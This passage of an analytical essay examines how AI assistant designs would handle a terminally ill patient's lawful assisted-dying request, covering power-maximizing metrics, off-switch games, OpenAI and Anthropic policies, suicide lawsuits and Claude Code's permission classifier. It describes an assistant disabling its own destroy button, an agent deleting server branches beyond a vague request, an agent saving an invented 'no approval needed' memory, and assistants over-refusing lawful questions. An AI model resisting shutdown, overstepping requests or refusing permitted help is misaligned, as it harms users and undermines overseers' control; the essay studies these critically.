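The proposition sets *δ* to zero, so the assistant counts only the person's power at the moment it chooses *k*. Heitzig and Potham expect a less short-sighted assistant to delay longer before an irreversible action, because the person keeps the power to decide until it acts. They argue that it will still obey eventually, because otherwise she would not really have the option. But once later power counts, the highest score comes from an option she has and never uses, as with channel capacity.

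Their remarks on self-harm are similar. They expect, "without formal analysis", that an assistant which values later power will supply the means only if it believes the person will most probably not use them. The 2025 paper does include a formal model, in which a person can reach *x* goals while awake and the assistant decides whether to give them a way of entering a permanent coma. In the coma they can reach only one goal, staying alive, so they have 0 bits. If *x* is 100 and *δ* is 0.99, the assistant provides the means only if the chance that the person will use them at any given step is below about one in a million. For someone with eight futures, the same inequality gives a limit of about one in 6,000.

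Such an assistant would rightly refuse to help someone in a crisis harm themselves. But it decides based on whether the person will act, not whether the decision is sound, and a patient with a settled decision is the most likely to act. Each time she confirms her decision, she gives the assistant more reason to refuse, whereas in Proposition 8 the same confirmation would have led it to obey.

Proposition 10 applies similar reasoning to the assistant itself. The user may have one button that pauses the assistant and another that destroys it, and the assistant can disable either. Having a button gives the user more power, but pausing the assistant removes its help temporarily, and destroying it removes its help permanently. For most settings, the assistant disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects the user to pause it too often, rely heavily on its help,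 or destroy it too often.

The thresholds in the proof are unreliable, because the proof measures power in bits but uses a formula from the 2025 paper that was designed for numbers of goals. Recalculating them in bits gives the same pattern. Suppose the assistant's help is worth 1 bit, *δ* is 0.99 and the user pauses the assistant in one step out of 100. The assistant then leaves the destroy button working only if it expects the user to press the button in fewer than about one step in 600.

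Heitzig and Potham list corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it, among the benefits of their approach. An assistant that disables its own destroy button is only partly corrigible. They reply that it does this only when doing so increases human power by their metric, so the behaviour may not be undesirable. But users might want to destroy the assistant because they think the metric is wrong.

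*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists survival among the behaviours that theory predicts for agents maximizing their own channel capacity. In Proposition 10, the assistant instead protects itself for the sake of someone else's power.

### How the formula counts a dead person

Whether this kind of assistant would prevent a death depends on how the formula counts someone who has died, a detail that a designer could easily overlook. As an illustration, with figures that come from neither paper, suppose that one person has 3 bits of power, *ξ* and *η* are both 1, and *δ* is 0.99. The assistant decides once and for all whether to prevent her death. For now, assume that she would live indefinitely if it did.

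While she lives, each step adds ⅛ to the sum, for a discounted total of 12.5, so *L* is −log₂ 12.5, or about −3.64 bits. Suppose that after her death she stays in the sum at 0 bits, because her state satisfies exactly one possible goal, being dead, and log₂ 1 is 0. Each step then adds 1, the total is 100, and *L* is about −6.64 bits. *L* is therefore 3 bits higher if she lives. With *β* at 1, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of preventing the death. With *β* at 5, the final value in the 2025 experiment, they are about 33,000 to 1.

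Now suppose that the dead drop out of the sum. Nothing is left to add up, the total is zero, and −log₂ 0 is infinite, so her death gets the best possible score. The formula measures how little powerlessness there is, and there is none if nobody is left to be powerless. Adding a second person with 3 bits removes the infinity but not the problem:

| Situation | Total powerlessness | Aggregate power *P* |
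|---|---|---|
| Both people alive | 0.25 | 2 bits |
| One has died and stays in the sum at 0 bits | 1.125 | −0.17 bits |
| One has died and drops out of the sum | 0.125 | 3 bits |

In the last row, a death raises aggregate power by a bit, whether or not anyone asked for the death, so an assistant that counted people this way would be a danger to everyone.

A designer could cause this by accident, though none would choose it. The models in the 2026 paper are finite and end in terminal states, where the sum stops. If a designer made death a terminal state in the one-person example, the total after death would be 1 instead of 100, and death would score about 3.6 bits better than life. Heitzig and Potham avoid this in their models of the coma and the destroy button by letting the final state repeat forever.

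Keeping the dead at 0 bits doesn't always rank them lowest either. The main version of the metric requires every state to satisfy some possible goal, so nobody's individual power can fall below zero. But a variant in an appendix counts only final outcomes, and it gives −2 bits to a person facing four equally likely outcomes that she cannot influence. An assistant using that variant would rank being dead above being alive in that situation.

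A single patient is enough to raise a problem of population ethics, which concerns how to compare outcomes with different people in them. Heitzig and Potham, however, expect such problems to arise "in very large contexts".

Philosophers have argued over a similar question about well-being. Ben Bradley holds that a dead person has a well-being level of zero. Luper (2009), reviewing Bradley's book *Well-being and Death*, objected that the dead have no level at all, just as the number 5 has no temperature. Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, agreed with Luper's conclusion. He imagined a man who is very well off as a child and as an adult but unconscious for a long period in between. Counting the unconscious years as zero would lower the man's average well-being, which most people would say was high.

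In a theory that adds up good things, the dispute makes little difference to the total, because adding zero is the same as adding nothing. It makes a large difference in Heitzig and Potham's formula, because a person at 0 bits adds more to the total than anyone with some power, while an absent person adds nothing.

If the dead drop out of the sum, the power metric has the same weakness that critics see in negative utilitarianism, the view that the only duty is to minimize suffering. Critics have objected since the 1950s that this view would approve of painlessly killing everyone. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) replies that ordinary utilitarianism is at least as vulnerable, because it would approve of killing everyone and replacing them with slightly happier beings. Keeping the dead in the sum at 0 bits is safer because it blocks both results for the power metric. Anyone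 killed would still count as powerless, even after being replaced. But this convention protects people by treating every death as a loss of power, including a death that the person chose.

### Making the person's decision count

Under both conventions, the scores are the same whether the patient has asked for an assisted death for months or has never mentioned it, but her prognosis does affect them. If she stays in the sum after death and her illness gives her a one-in-30 chance of dying each day, the expected total is about 80 for preventing the assisted death and 100 for allowing it. Prevention scores better by only a third of a bit, because she will soon be at 0 bits anyway. With *β* at 1, the odds of prevention are about 5 to 4, so chance largely decides her case. Two patients with identical records could get different answers, and the assistant could not explain the difference by anything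 about either patient.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a variant that would respond to her decision. The assistant would estimate how likely she is to have each goal and weight the goal by that probability. If it gives probability *w* to an assisted death and divides the rest among her eight other futures, the odds of allowing the death at *β* = 1 are *w* to 1 − *w*, assuming that we ignore her illness and keep her in the sum after death. If all nine goals are equally likely, the odds are 1 to 8, the same as before. If the assistant is 90% sure that she wants an assisted death, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of allowing it.

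Her decision now counts, but *w* measures only what she wants, not whether she has decision-making capacity, knows the alternatives or is free from pressure. A person in a suicidal crisis could have the same *w* as a patient whom two doctors have assessed, and the assistant would then treat them alike.

Another risk is that the assistant updates its beliefs at the wrong speed. It drifts back towards preventing the death if it quickly forgets what she has said, while learning too slowly may leave it favouring the death after she has changed her mind.

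## What current AI assistants do about suicidal users and irreversible actions

There is no public sign that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude, trains its assistant to maximize empowerment or the human-power metric. Both companies rely largely on written descriptions of the behaviour they want. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists empowering users among the company's aims, but it forbids models to pursue any goal beyond the instructions that apply to them. The forbidden goals include self-preservation and evading shutdown, so an assistant that disabled its own destroy button would break the rules. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously".

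Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. By its own account, the document plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic also wants people to remain able to oversee Claude models and, if necessary, prevent them from acting.

Such documents record what a company intends. OpenAI admits that the models it has released do not yet fully follow its own.

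### OpenAI's rules on self-harm and on users' decisions

OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is at the top level, called root, so neither a user nor a business building on the model can switch it off. The assistant should tell a suicidal person that they are not alone and that people can help, and urge them to get help immediately if they are in imminent danger. It should do the same when the context strongly suggests a risk to someone's life, even if the person hasn't mentioned suicide. It must not change the subject or end the conversation. OpenAI's examples of bad answers include cheerfully telling the person how much there is to live for.

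These rules date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026. The updates mostly concern teenagers, and the notes list no change to the self-harm rules for adults.

On other matters the assistant may politely push back if a request seems bad for the user, but it should remain "respectful of the user's final decisions". It must also not intervene on its own initiative. If a user has trouble with a colleague, it can suggest what to say but must never message the colleague unasked. In another example, a user is frightened by a stranger outside the house. The assistant should advise calling the emergency services, and OpenAI uses the label "Overstepping" for an answer in which the assistant contacts the police itself.

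The company keeps more power to intervene for itself than it gives the model. It monitors conversations automatically and, after human review, may refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police.

In a study published in 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, asking each chatbot every question 100 times. Thirteen clinicians had sorted the questions by risk. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions in the highest risk group, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those in the lowest. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the levels of risk in the middle, where a question about assisted dying is likely to fall. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

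### What happens when a conversation looks dangerous

Adults who use ChatGPT can name a friend, relative or carer for OpenAI to alert if the user seems to be in danger. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the contact must first accept the role. If automated monitoring then detects talk of self-harm that looks serious, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers examine the case and decide whether to send an alert, aiming to finish within an hour. The alert gives the general reason for concern but no details of the chat. The user can remove the contact at any time.

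Teenagers have less say than adults. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users who say they are 13 to 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, automatically get a version with stronger protections. Parents who have linked their account to their child's are notified in some high-risk situations. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (September 2025) had already announced that the company would also try to contact the parents of a suicidal user under 18 and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities.

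| Step | Closest category | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the number of a crisis line | Procedural safeguard | Use it or not |
| Refusing instructions for self-harm | Refusal to help | Keep talking to the assistant |
| Alerting a trusted contact | Procedural safeguard | Decline to name a contact, or remove them |
| Alerting a linked parent | Override | Talk to the parent |
| Contacting the authorities | Override | Nothing to stop the call |
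| Applying the under-18 version | Eligibility criterion | Show that the age estimate is wrong |

The first and third rows don't fit their category well, because a phone number or an alert doesn't test anyone's choice. They are there because they bring in help without taking over the decision.

The two overrides are easy to defend in a suicidal crisis, when the person needs other people immediately. Calling for help is soft paternalism as long as someone then sees the person. The age rule is cruder than its legal equivalent because Jersey's doctors can check a date of birth, while OpenAI estimates age from how people use ChatGPT and treats doubtful cases as under 18.

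### A lawful question about assisted dying

Suppose the Jersey patient asks ChatGPT how to contact the Assisted Dying Service. OpenAI's section on self-harm does not mention assisted dying. OpenAI's general rules favour an answer, since the assistant should refuse only when the rules require it and should give medical and legal information while pointing people to a professional. But if the model classes her question as a request for help with self-harm, the ban on such help applies and nothing she says can lift it. The company wants the model to do nothing when two root rules conflict, which would leave her message to the Service unsent if the assistant handles her mail.

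Her question is better read as one about a lawful medical service. Under Jersey's law, an assisted death there is not suicide, and the contact details and the eight steps of the process are public. An assistant can explain them without describing any method, and can ask how she is in the same reply. Adding a crisis line does her little harm, but giving her one instead of an answer treats her as someone in crisis, when she is trying to start a process in which two doctors would check whether she is. A mistaken alert to her trusted contact could do more damage if that contact is a sister who opposes her decision.

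She would at least probably know about a refusal, because OpenAI's models are supposed to say when they cannot carry out an instruction rather than quietly drop her message.

McBain's method would suit this problem well. Researchers could ask each assistant the same question about the law with and without signs of a crisis, and name places where assisted dying is legal and places where it isn't. They would need to count both the crises an assistant missed and the lawful questions it refused to answer, because a test that used only messages from people in crisis would give a perfect score to an assistant that never discussed death.

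### Raine v. OpenAI and the lawsuits that followed

In 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their seven claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that the company told the court Adam had described years of suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That number may help OpenAI on causation, but it gives little support to the idea that a referral is an adequate safeguard, since a teenager who has passed over the same advice 100 times needs somebody to do something else.

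Many more cases have followed. In one federal suit, the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself claims that ChatGPT drove him to it. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) records that a judge let the suit proceed in April 2026 despite a related state case. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate but co-ordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) examines these and five new private complaints. The same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three suits in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. All of these are allegations, and a ruling that a case may proceed does not settle who was at fault.

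The lawsuits give developers a strong reason to prevent suicides, because a family can sue over a death that a chatbot failed to prevent. But a dying patient whose assistant wouldn't explain the law on assisted dying has no obvious injury to sue over, and may not live long enough to complain. A cautious company could therefore make its assistant refuse anything that resembles a question about suicide, and the people it turned away would probably never sue.

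### What California requires

California Legislature's *CA SB243* covers companion chatbots, which people use for company and conversation. An operator may not let its chatbot engage with users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. According to a summary by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), the protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the details on its website. The operator must also remind minors every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break.

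From 1 July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report that gives the number of crisis referrals they issued in the past year and describes their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts.

The referral count will be hard to interpret. Suppose two operators each have 1,000 users in crisis. One refers 900 of them, plus 100 people who were never at risk. The other refers 300 of them, plus 700 people who were not at risk. Both would report 1,000 referrals. The report also omits any crisis the system fails to recognize, just as a doctor's own notifications of euthanasia omit cases the doctor doesn't recognize as euthanasia. An outside check of a random sample of conversations would reveal the difference between the operators, but it would reduce users' privacy.

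### Asking before deleting, paying or sending

Assistants that act as agents can delete files, send messages and spend money, so they can make irreversible mistakes in their user's name. OpenAI wants them to prefer actions that are easy to undo. If a user asks for a clean-up of old promotional email, the assistant should offer to archive it instead of deleting it, and show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. It should also ask before an action with serious consequences if the instruction looks like a slip, such as a missing "not". An assistant guided by Heitzig and Potham's power metric would behave in much the same way, asking when a mistake is likely and waiting does little harm.

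For longer jobs, OpenAI says the user and the assistant should agree in advance on what the assistant may do, how much it may spend and when it must come back for approval. In OpenAI's example of a business trip to London, the assistant proposes dates, a hotel area and a $4,000 limit, then waits for the user to approve them. It may not exceed the agreed limits without the user's approval, even if it thinks doing so would help them. An assistant managing a patient's calendar therefore has no authority to cancel her second assessment for her own good. This rules out protective override more plainly than anything OpenAI has written about self-harm.

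Agents can now also make purchases. OpenAI's *Release notes* from November 2026 explain how to add a bank card for an agent to use, and warn that approving a purchase does not guarantee that the order has gone through.

### Do people read the prompts?

The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, which long asked permission before running most commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering article, reported that users approved 93% of these requests and were suffering from "approval fatigue". By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

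Most commands are harmless, so a person who read every prompt closely might also approve 97% of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it was measuring. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

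The testers had no work of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than programmers protecting a real project. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make the prompts optional. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain unless repetition itself wears people down. OpenAI's rules contain a similar warning that too many trivial confirmations could get people into the habit of approving everything.

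Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

People pay more attention to some approval requests than others. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger. But plans also come up less often than commands, describe something the user cares about and arrive before the work has started.

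### Replacing the person with a classifier

Anthropic responded by having Claude stop asking for permission for most actions. In "auto mode", a second AI model checks each risky action against the user's instructions and blocks it if it seems dangerous or unauthorized. Claude then looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude goes back to asking for permission. Auto mode became the default for most individual Claude Code users in August 2026, and in late October Anthropic planned to extend it to most Claude apps.

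This classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they should have caught about 16. The human check added very little to the automatic one because the two tended to miss the same commands, as two doctors may overlook the same depressed patients.

Evidence from real use is consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

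The earlier engineering article is unusually clear about the trade-off between mistaken approval and mistaken refusal. In the classifier it describes, a fast filter flags actions that look suspicious, and a slower stage reconsiders only those.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions, and the second from only 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented figure), the second stage prevents about 810 needless blocks in every 10,000 actions and lets through about one more dangerous action. That tradeoff is good when a needless block means only a few seconds' delay and a retry. The Jersey patient could lose the choice because of a needless block or die because of a mistaken approval, so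 neither rate in the bottom row would be acceptable for deciding her request.

Auto mode mostly checks whether the user authorized an action, not whether the user's choice is wise, so blocking a command that the user never wanted does not override the user. The agent can never take some actions in this mode, such as sending secret data outside the company. Even then, the agent is only refusing to help, because the user can leave the mode or run the command personally.

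### The deleted branches

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents have misbehaved. In one, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, stored on a programmer's own machine or on a shared server. Claude listed the branches on the server and deleted those that matched a pattern, but the user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic treats this as an irreversible action based on a vague request, and says auto mode would now block it.

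Asking the user "Are you sure?" might not have helped, because the user did want a clean-up and would probably have said yes. The mistake was in how Claude had understood the instruction. A useful confirmation step would have listed the branches and shown that they were on the shared server. For the same reason, an assistant writing to the Assisted Dying Service should show the patient the message and the recipient, not just ask whether she wants to continue.

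Anthropic found a related error when it reviewed the dangerous actions its classifier had let through. The classifier had usually detected the danger but treated something the user said earlier as permission, without checking that it covered that action. Jersey's drafters guarded against this error by requiring the patient to request each new step. Her agreement to a first assessment is no evidence that she agrees to later steps.

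### When a safeguard becomes routine

A programmer may see hundreds of prompts in a week, but a patient goes through an assisted-dying procedure once, so she is unlikely to repeat her request out of habit. Habit might instead affect people who handle many requests, such as a doctor completing a familiar form or a reviewer reading files that are almost always in order.

The secretaries of Dutch review committees mark nearly all files in advance as raising no questions. Members reclassify a few of these, so some reviewers are clearly paying attention, but the reclassifications can't show how many faults they overlook.

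Anthropic's experiment suggests a way to find out. The committees could occasionally add an invented file with a serious fault, such as a missing consultation, and count how many reviewers notice it. Airports already test security staff this way, by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The invented files would not delay any patients, and if few reviewers noticed the faults, the committees would have reason to give each reviewer fewer files or change what the form asks.

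## Whether an AI assistant can be bound to procedure instead of override

Confirmation prompts wear people down because they come so often. Irreversible personal choices are rare, so a designer could attach a much fuller procedure to each one. When a user asks for something irreversible, the assistant may inform the user, hold the request for a fixed time, call in an independent human, and keep a record that the user can read. The user can withdraw the request at any time. After these steps, the assistant must let the user proceed, even if it still predicts a bad outcome. This rule could pass the four tests of a genuine procedure, but only if the assistant actually meets that last requirement.

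### Standing aside when the assistant is someone's voice

An assistant that stands aside doesn't obstruct the user by losing messages, cancelling appointments or arguing until the user gives up. It could still openly decline to do part of the work itself, as Jersey's health professionals can.

This distinction fails if the assistant is the user's only means of communication. If a neighbour refuses to make a phone call for the Jersey patient with motor neurone disease, she can ask someone else, but if her speech device won't relay the request, she has no way to ask anyone. For her, standing aside has to include relaying her words. The assistant's duty can be limited to passing the message she approved to the lawful service and doing nothing else towards the death.

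An AI assistant should not run its own assessment. Doctors in the lawful process can examine the person, speak to them alone and answer to a court. Any waiting period the assistant imposed would come on top of the legal one. There is also no agreed set of correct answers to train it on. Owen, a professor of psychological medicine, said in the talk *Capacity to end one's own life?* (2024) that experts are only "at the foothills" of knowing how to define this kind of capacity and assess it reliably. Nitschke's planned test would nevertheless have an avatar talk to the person and then decide whether they have capacity. Euronews reported that nobody had independently validated the software, and that Nitschke hoped for now to run it alongside psychiatric reviews.

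The House of Lords debated the role of AI in January 2026, while the assisted dying bill for England and Wales was still before Parliament. An amendment published by UK Parliament would have banned AI from carrying out "any functions" under the law. Its sponsor, Baroness Coffey, said she had made it blunt to get a debate (Parallel Parliament, *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Debate*, 2026), and the Bishop of Hereford thought it too blunt. Read literally, it might have stopped a patient from making her declaration through an AI speech device. A better rule would ban AI from judging whether a patient has capacity or is under pressure, but allow it to relay the patient's messages.

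### Paying for good procedure

A developer could train the assistant by rewarding each safeguard it completes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook warning that a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Similarly, an assistant that earned one point each for informing, delaying, consulting and recording would get four points for completing the procedure once, and eight if it found a reason to repeat it.

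Rewarding the assistant only when it finishes the procedure and stands aside would remove that incentive but create a far worse one. The assistant would have a reason to encourage irreversible requests, because it would get no reward from users who never made one. No developer should accept that when the choice is about death. Penalizing each breach, with no bonus for success, is safer because an assistant that receives no requests already has the best possible score. It would still have a mild reason to discourage people from asking.

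An empowerment maximizer will also accept any finite penalty if blocking a request preserves enough empowerment. Suppose it loses 100 bits for blocking a request after the procedure has ended. Blocking the patient with 30 days to live preserves about 87 bits, so it allows the request. Blocking a patient with 1,000 days to live preserves nearly 3,000 bits, so it blocks her. To protect both patients from override, the designer has to remove blocking from the maximizer's options altogether.

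### A constraint on outcomes or on conduct

A constraint can bind an AI assistant to procedure instead of override. The assistant pursues a separate objective, but only through actions the constraint permits, no matter how highly a forbidden action would score.

Heitzig and Potham suggest one constraint of this kind, under which an assistant could serve its user as long as aggregate human power does not fall in the long run. An action is permissible if

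expected total powerlessness afterwards ≤ 2^(−*ηP*) / (1 − *δ*).

The right-hand side is the discounted total if aggregate power *P* stayed at today's level forever. For one person with 3 bits, *η* = 1 and *δ* = 0.99, this limit is 12.5. If she dies and is still counted in the sum at 0 bits, the total is 100, which exceeds the limit, so the rule forbids standing aside.

In the dying patient's case, the limit also forbids preventing the assisted death. Her illness will soon kill her anyway, so prevention still gives a total of about 80, far above the limit. No permissible action is left, and the designer needs another rule to decide what happens. Heitzig and Potham give a similar warning about a simpler constraint, under which long-term power may never decrease.

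In a larger population, whether the constraint permits one person's death depends on how much power other people gain. If 1,000 people have 3 bits each and one of them dies, the constraint is still satisfied if each of the others gains about 0.01 bits. A higher *ξ*, the setting for inequality, gives individuals more protection. Heitzig and Potham prove that if everyone starts with 1 bit, gains to 2^*ξ* − 1 other people can never make up for taking away one person's last bit. That is seven other people when *ξ* is 3, and just over 1,000 when it is 10. But the constraint protects her power rather than her decision. A strict enough version would rule out every assisted death, and a looser one would permit hers only if other people's power changed in the right way.

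A constraint on the assistant's own conduct avoids these problems. Such a constraint could let the assistant hold a request for at most a set number of hours, counted from the first request and never restarted, and then require it to send the message. Checking whether the assistant complied doesn't require calculating the value of a life.

It is difficult to get a language model to follow such a rule reliably. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives an example of how a rule like this can weaken. A user asked an agent to delete a file and, when the agent asked for confirmation, told it to just go ahead. The agent saved a note that this user preferred action without approval, "even for irreversible actions", though the user had never stated such a preference. The researchers then gave the agent a riskier job, removing a step that reapplied the access policy for stored data. Without the note, which contains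 an instruction not to ask, the agent asked first and did nothing unsafe in ten attempts. The timer and the release of the message therefore belong in separate software that the model cannot edit.

Current tests would not show whether an assistant lets an irreversible choice go ahead once the user has confirmed it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) accepts either a refusal or a request for confirmation when an instruction is irreversible and high-stakes, so an assistant that refused every such instruction could score as well on those items as one that asked and then complied. *DelegationBench* (2026) draws finer distinctions across its 156 scenarios. It separates asking for permission from asking for a missing fact, and includes pairs of scenarios that differ in a single feature, such as whether a file is moved to the trash or deleted permanently. A test of the procedure would need one more stage, after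 the user has confirmed and the waiting period has ended, to show whether the assistant lets the choice go ahead or raises a new objection.

### Leaving the assistant unsure what the person wants

An assistance game is meant to give a robot an objective that leads it to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it as a game in which the two receive the same payoff, which depends on the human's values, but only the human knows those values. The robot has to learn them from what the human says and does.

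Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) when a robot would let someone switch it off. In the game, the robot is considering an action and can take it immediately, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human can approve the action or press the switch.

Suppose the action is worth 10 to her with probability *q* and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. If *q* is 0.6, acting immediately is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 if she always judges correctly, because she allows the action only when it is good. The paper proves that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be good or bad for her.

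People make mistakes, however. If she presses the wrong button with probability *e*, waiting is worth 10(*q* − *e*) and acting immediately is worth 10(2*q* − 1). For any *q* above one half, the robot therefore waits only if

*e* < 1 − *q*.

A robot should let a human switch it off only if her error rate is lower than the robot's chance of being wrong. If the robot is 60% sure it is right, her error rate must be below 40%, and if it is 99% sure, below 1%. The paper uses a more realistic human, who errs less when more is at stake, and finds the same tension. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not show the toddler a big red off switch.

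This model can also describe a protective assistant. The assistant's action is to block the patient's request, and the patient presses the switch by overruling the block. If its designers have built the assistant to be certain that death is always bad for people, it will let her overrule it only if it thinks she never makes mistakes, so in effect it treats every patient as the toddler. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. It showed that five statistics determine what the robot does, none of which reflects whether the person has a right to decide.

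Making the assistant less sure of itself helps only up to a point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot serves people best when its uncertainty matches the evidence. A robot that is too uncertain keeps asking and gets little done, and this problem grows with the number of options it has.

They also assumed that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the switch, use that source instead, and decide for itself. An assistant that has read a patient's messages for months has such a source. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls deference "hostage to the information architecture". It also cites work by Smitha Milli and colleagues showing that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their inferred preferences can serve them better than one that follows their orders. That is a reasonable argument for letting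 a robot correct a typing error, but when a patient makes a request about their own death, it gives the assistant a reason to put its own inference ahead of the request.

A less obvious weakness is that the standard game assumes a person's values don't change. Suppose the patient asks for an assisted death ten times and then withdraws the request, and the assistant treats each statement as an independent signal that is 90% reliable. After the withdrawal, it would still put the odds that she wants the death at more than 300 million to one. A better model would let preferences change, but under Jersey's rule a withdrawal ends the process, so no one has to estimate what she wants.

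Research on shutting down AI systems is also relevant. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that agents that care about human preferences will treat human interference as a credible signal that carrying on is a mistake. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about whether to carry on, because the agent has no preference between running for a shorter time and a longer one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches, treating shutdown as a special case of an assistance game. If this worked, the patient could always switch off her assistant, but she would still need it to carry her message while it was on.

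### Algorithms that ask for help

Most learning algorithms work by trial and error, which doesn't work when a single error can be catastrophic. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The agent's score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so small risks accumulate. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

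Their first result is that, in general, an agent either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and what the mentor did in one situation is almost as good in a similar one, then the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero over time.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended this to agents that must also do useful work. The guaranteed limit on the average shortfall can fall very slowly. Over *T* steps, it shrinks roughly as *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)), where *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. Halving it takes 16 times as many steps with one feature and about four million times as many with ten.

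These methods suit a surgical robot better than an assistant handling a request to die. The agent is judged against the mentor, so if the mentor blocks every request, an agent that does the same gets a perfect score. The agent also learns to stop asking once a case looks familiar, which is a fault when the issue is consent. The doctors' findings about a hundred similar patients do not show whether this patient is free from pressure, so somebody has to ask her even if the assistant has seen the situation many times.

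These methods are more useful for deciding when to involve a human. *Learning to defer* is the technical name for handing a decision to an expert, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an agent should do so when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's loss plus any loss from asking. Deferring is most useful before an irreversible step, because afterwards it may be too late to prevent harm. An assistant should therefore call in a human at the start of the fixed delay, while there is still time for a conversation.

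### One request, four assistants

The Jersey patient dictates her first message to the Assisted Dying Service. What happens next depends on which assistant she has.

| Assistant | First message | After the doctors approve | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment maximizer | Withholds it, if it plans far enough ahead | Blocks the death | Nothing about her decision |
| Human-power maximizer | May ask for confirmation, then may withhold it | Probably blocks, with an element of chance | Her prognosis and the designer's settings |
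| Assistance-game agent | Sends it, unless already confident that she is mistaken | Usually stands aside | Evidence about what she wants, and its starting assumptions |
| Procedure-bound assistant | Shows her the text and recipient, then sends it | Stands aside | Her withdrawal |

The human-power maximizer is the hardest to predict. If it counts later power, the odds of prevention rise with *β*, the strength of maximization. They are about 5 to 4 when *β* is 1 and about 3 to 1 when *β* is 5.

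The assistance-game agent has a good reason to send the message, because she can still withdraw and the doctors' findings will be informative. Suppose, as in the earlier example with correlated errors, that 5% of requests are mistaken and that both doctors approve 12% of the mistaken requests and 93% of the sound ones. After both approve, the chance of a mistake is about 0.7%. The agent then does not intervene unless it considers a mistaken approval (*A*) more than about 147 times as bad as a mistaken refusal (*R*).

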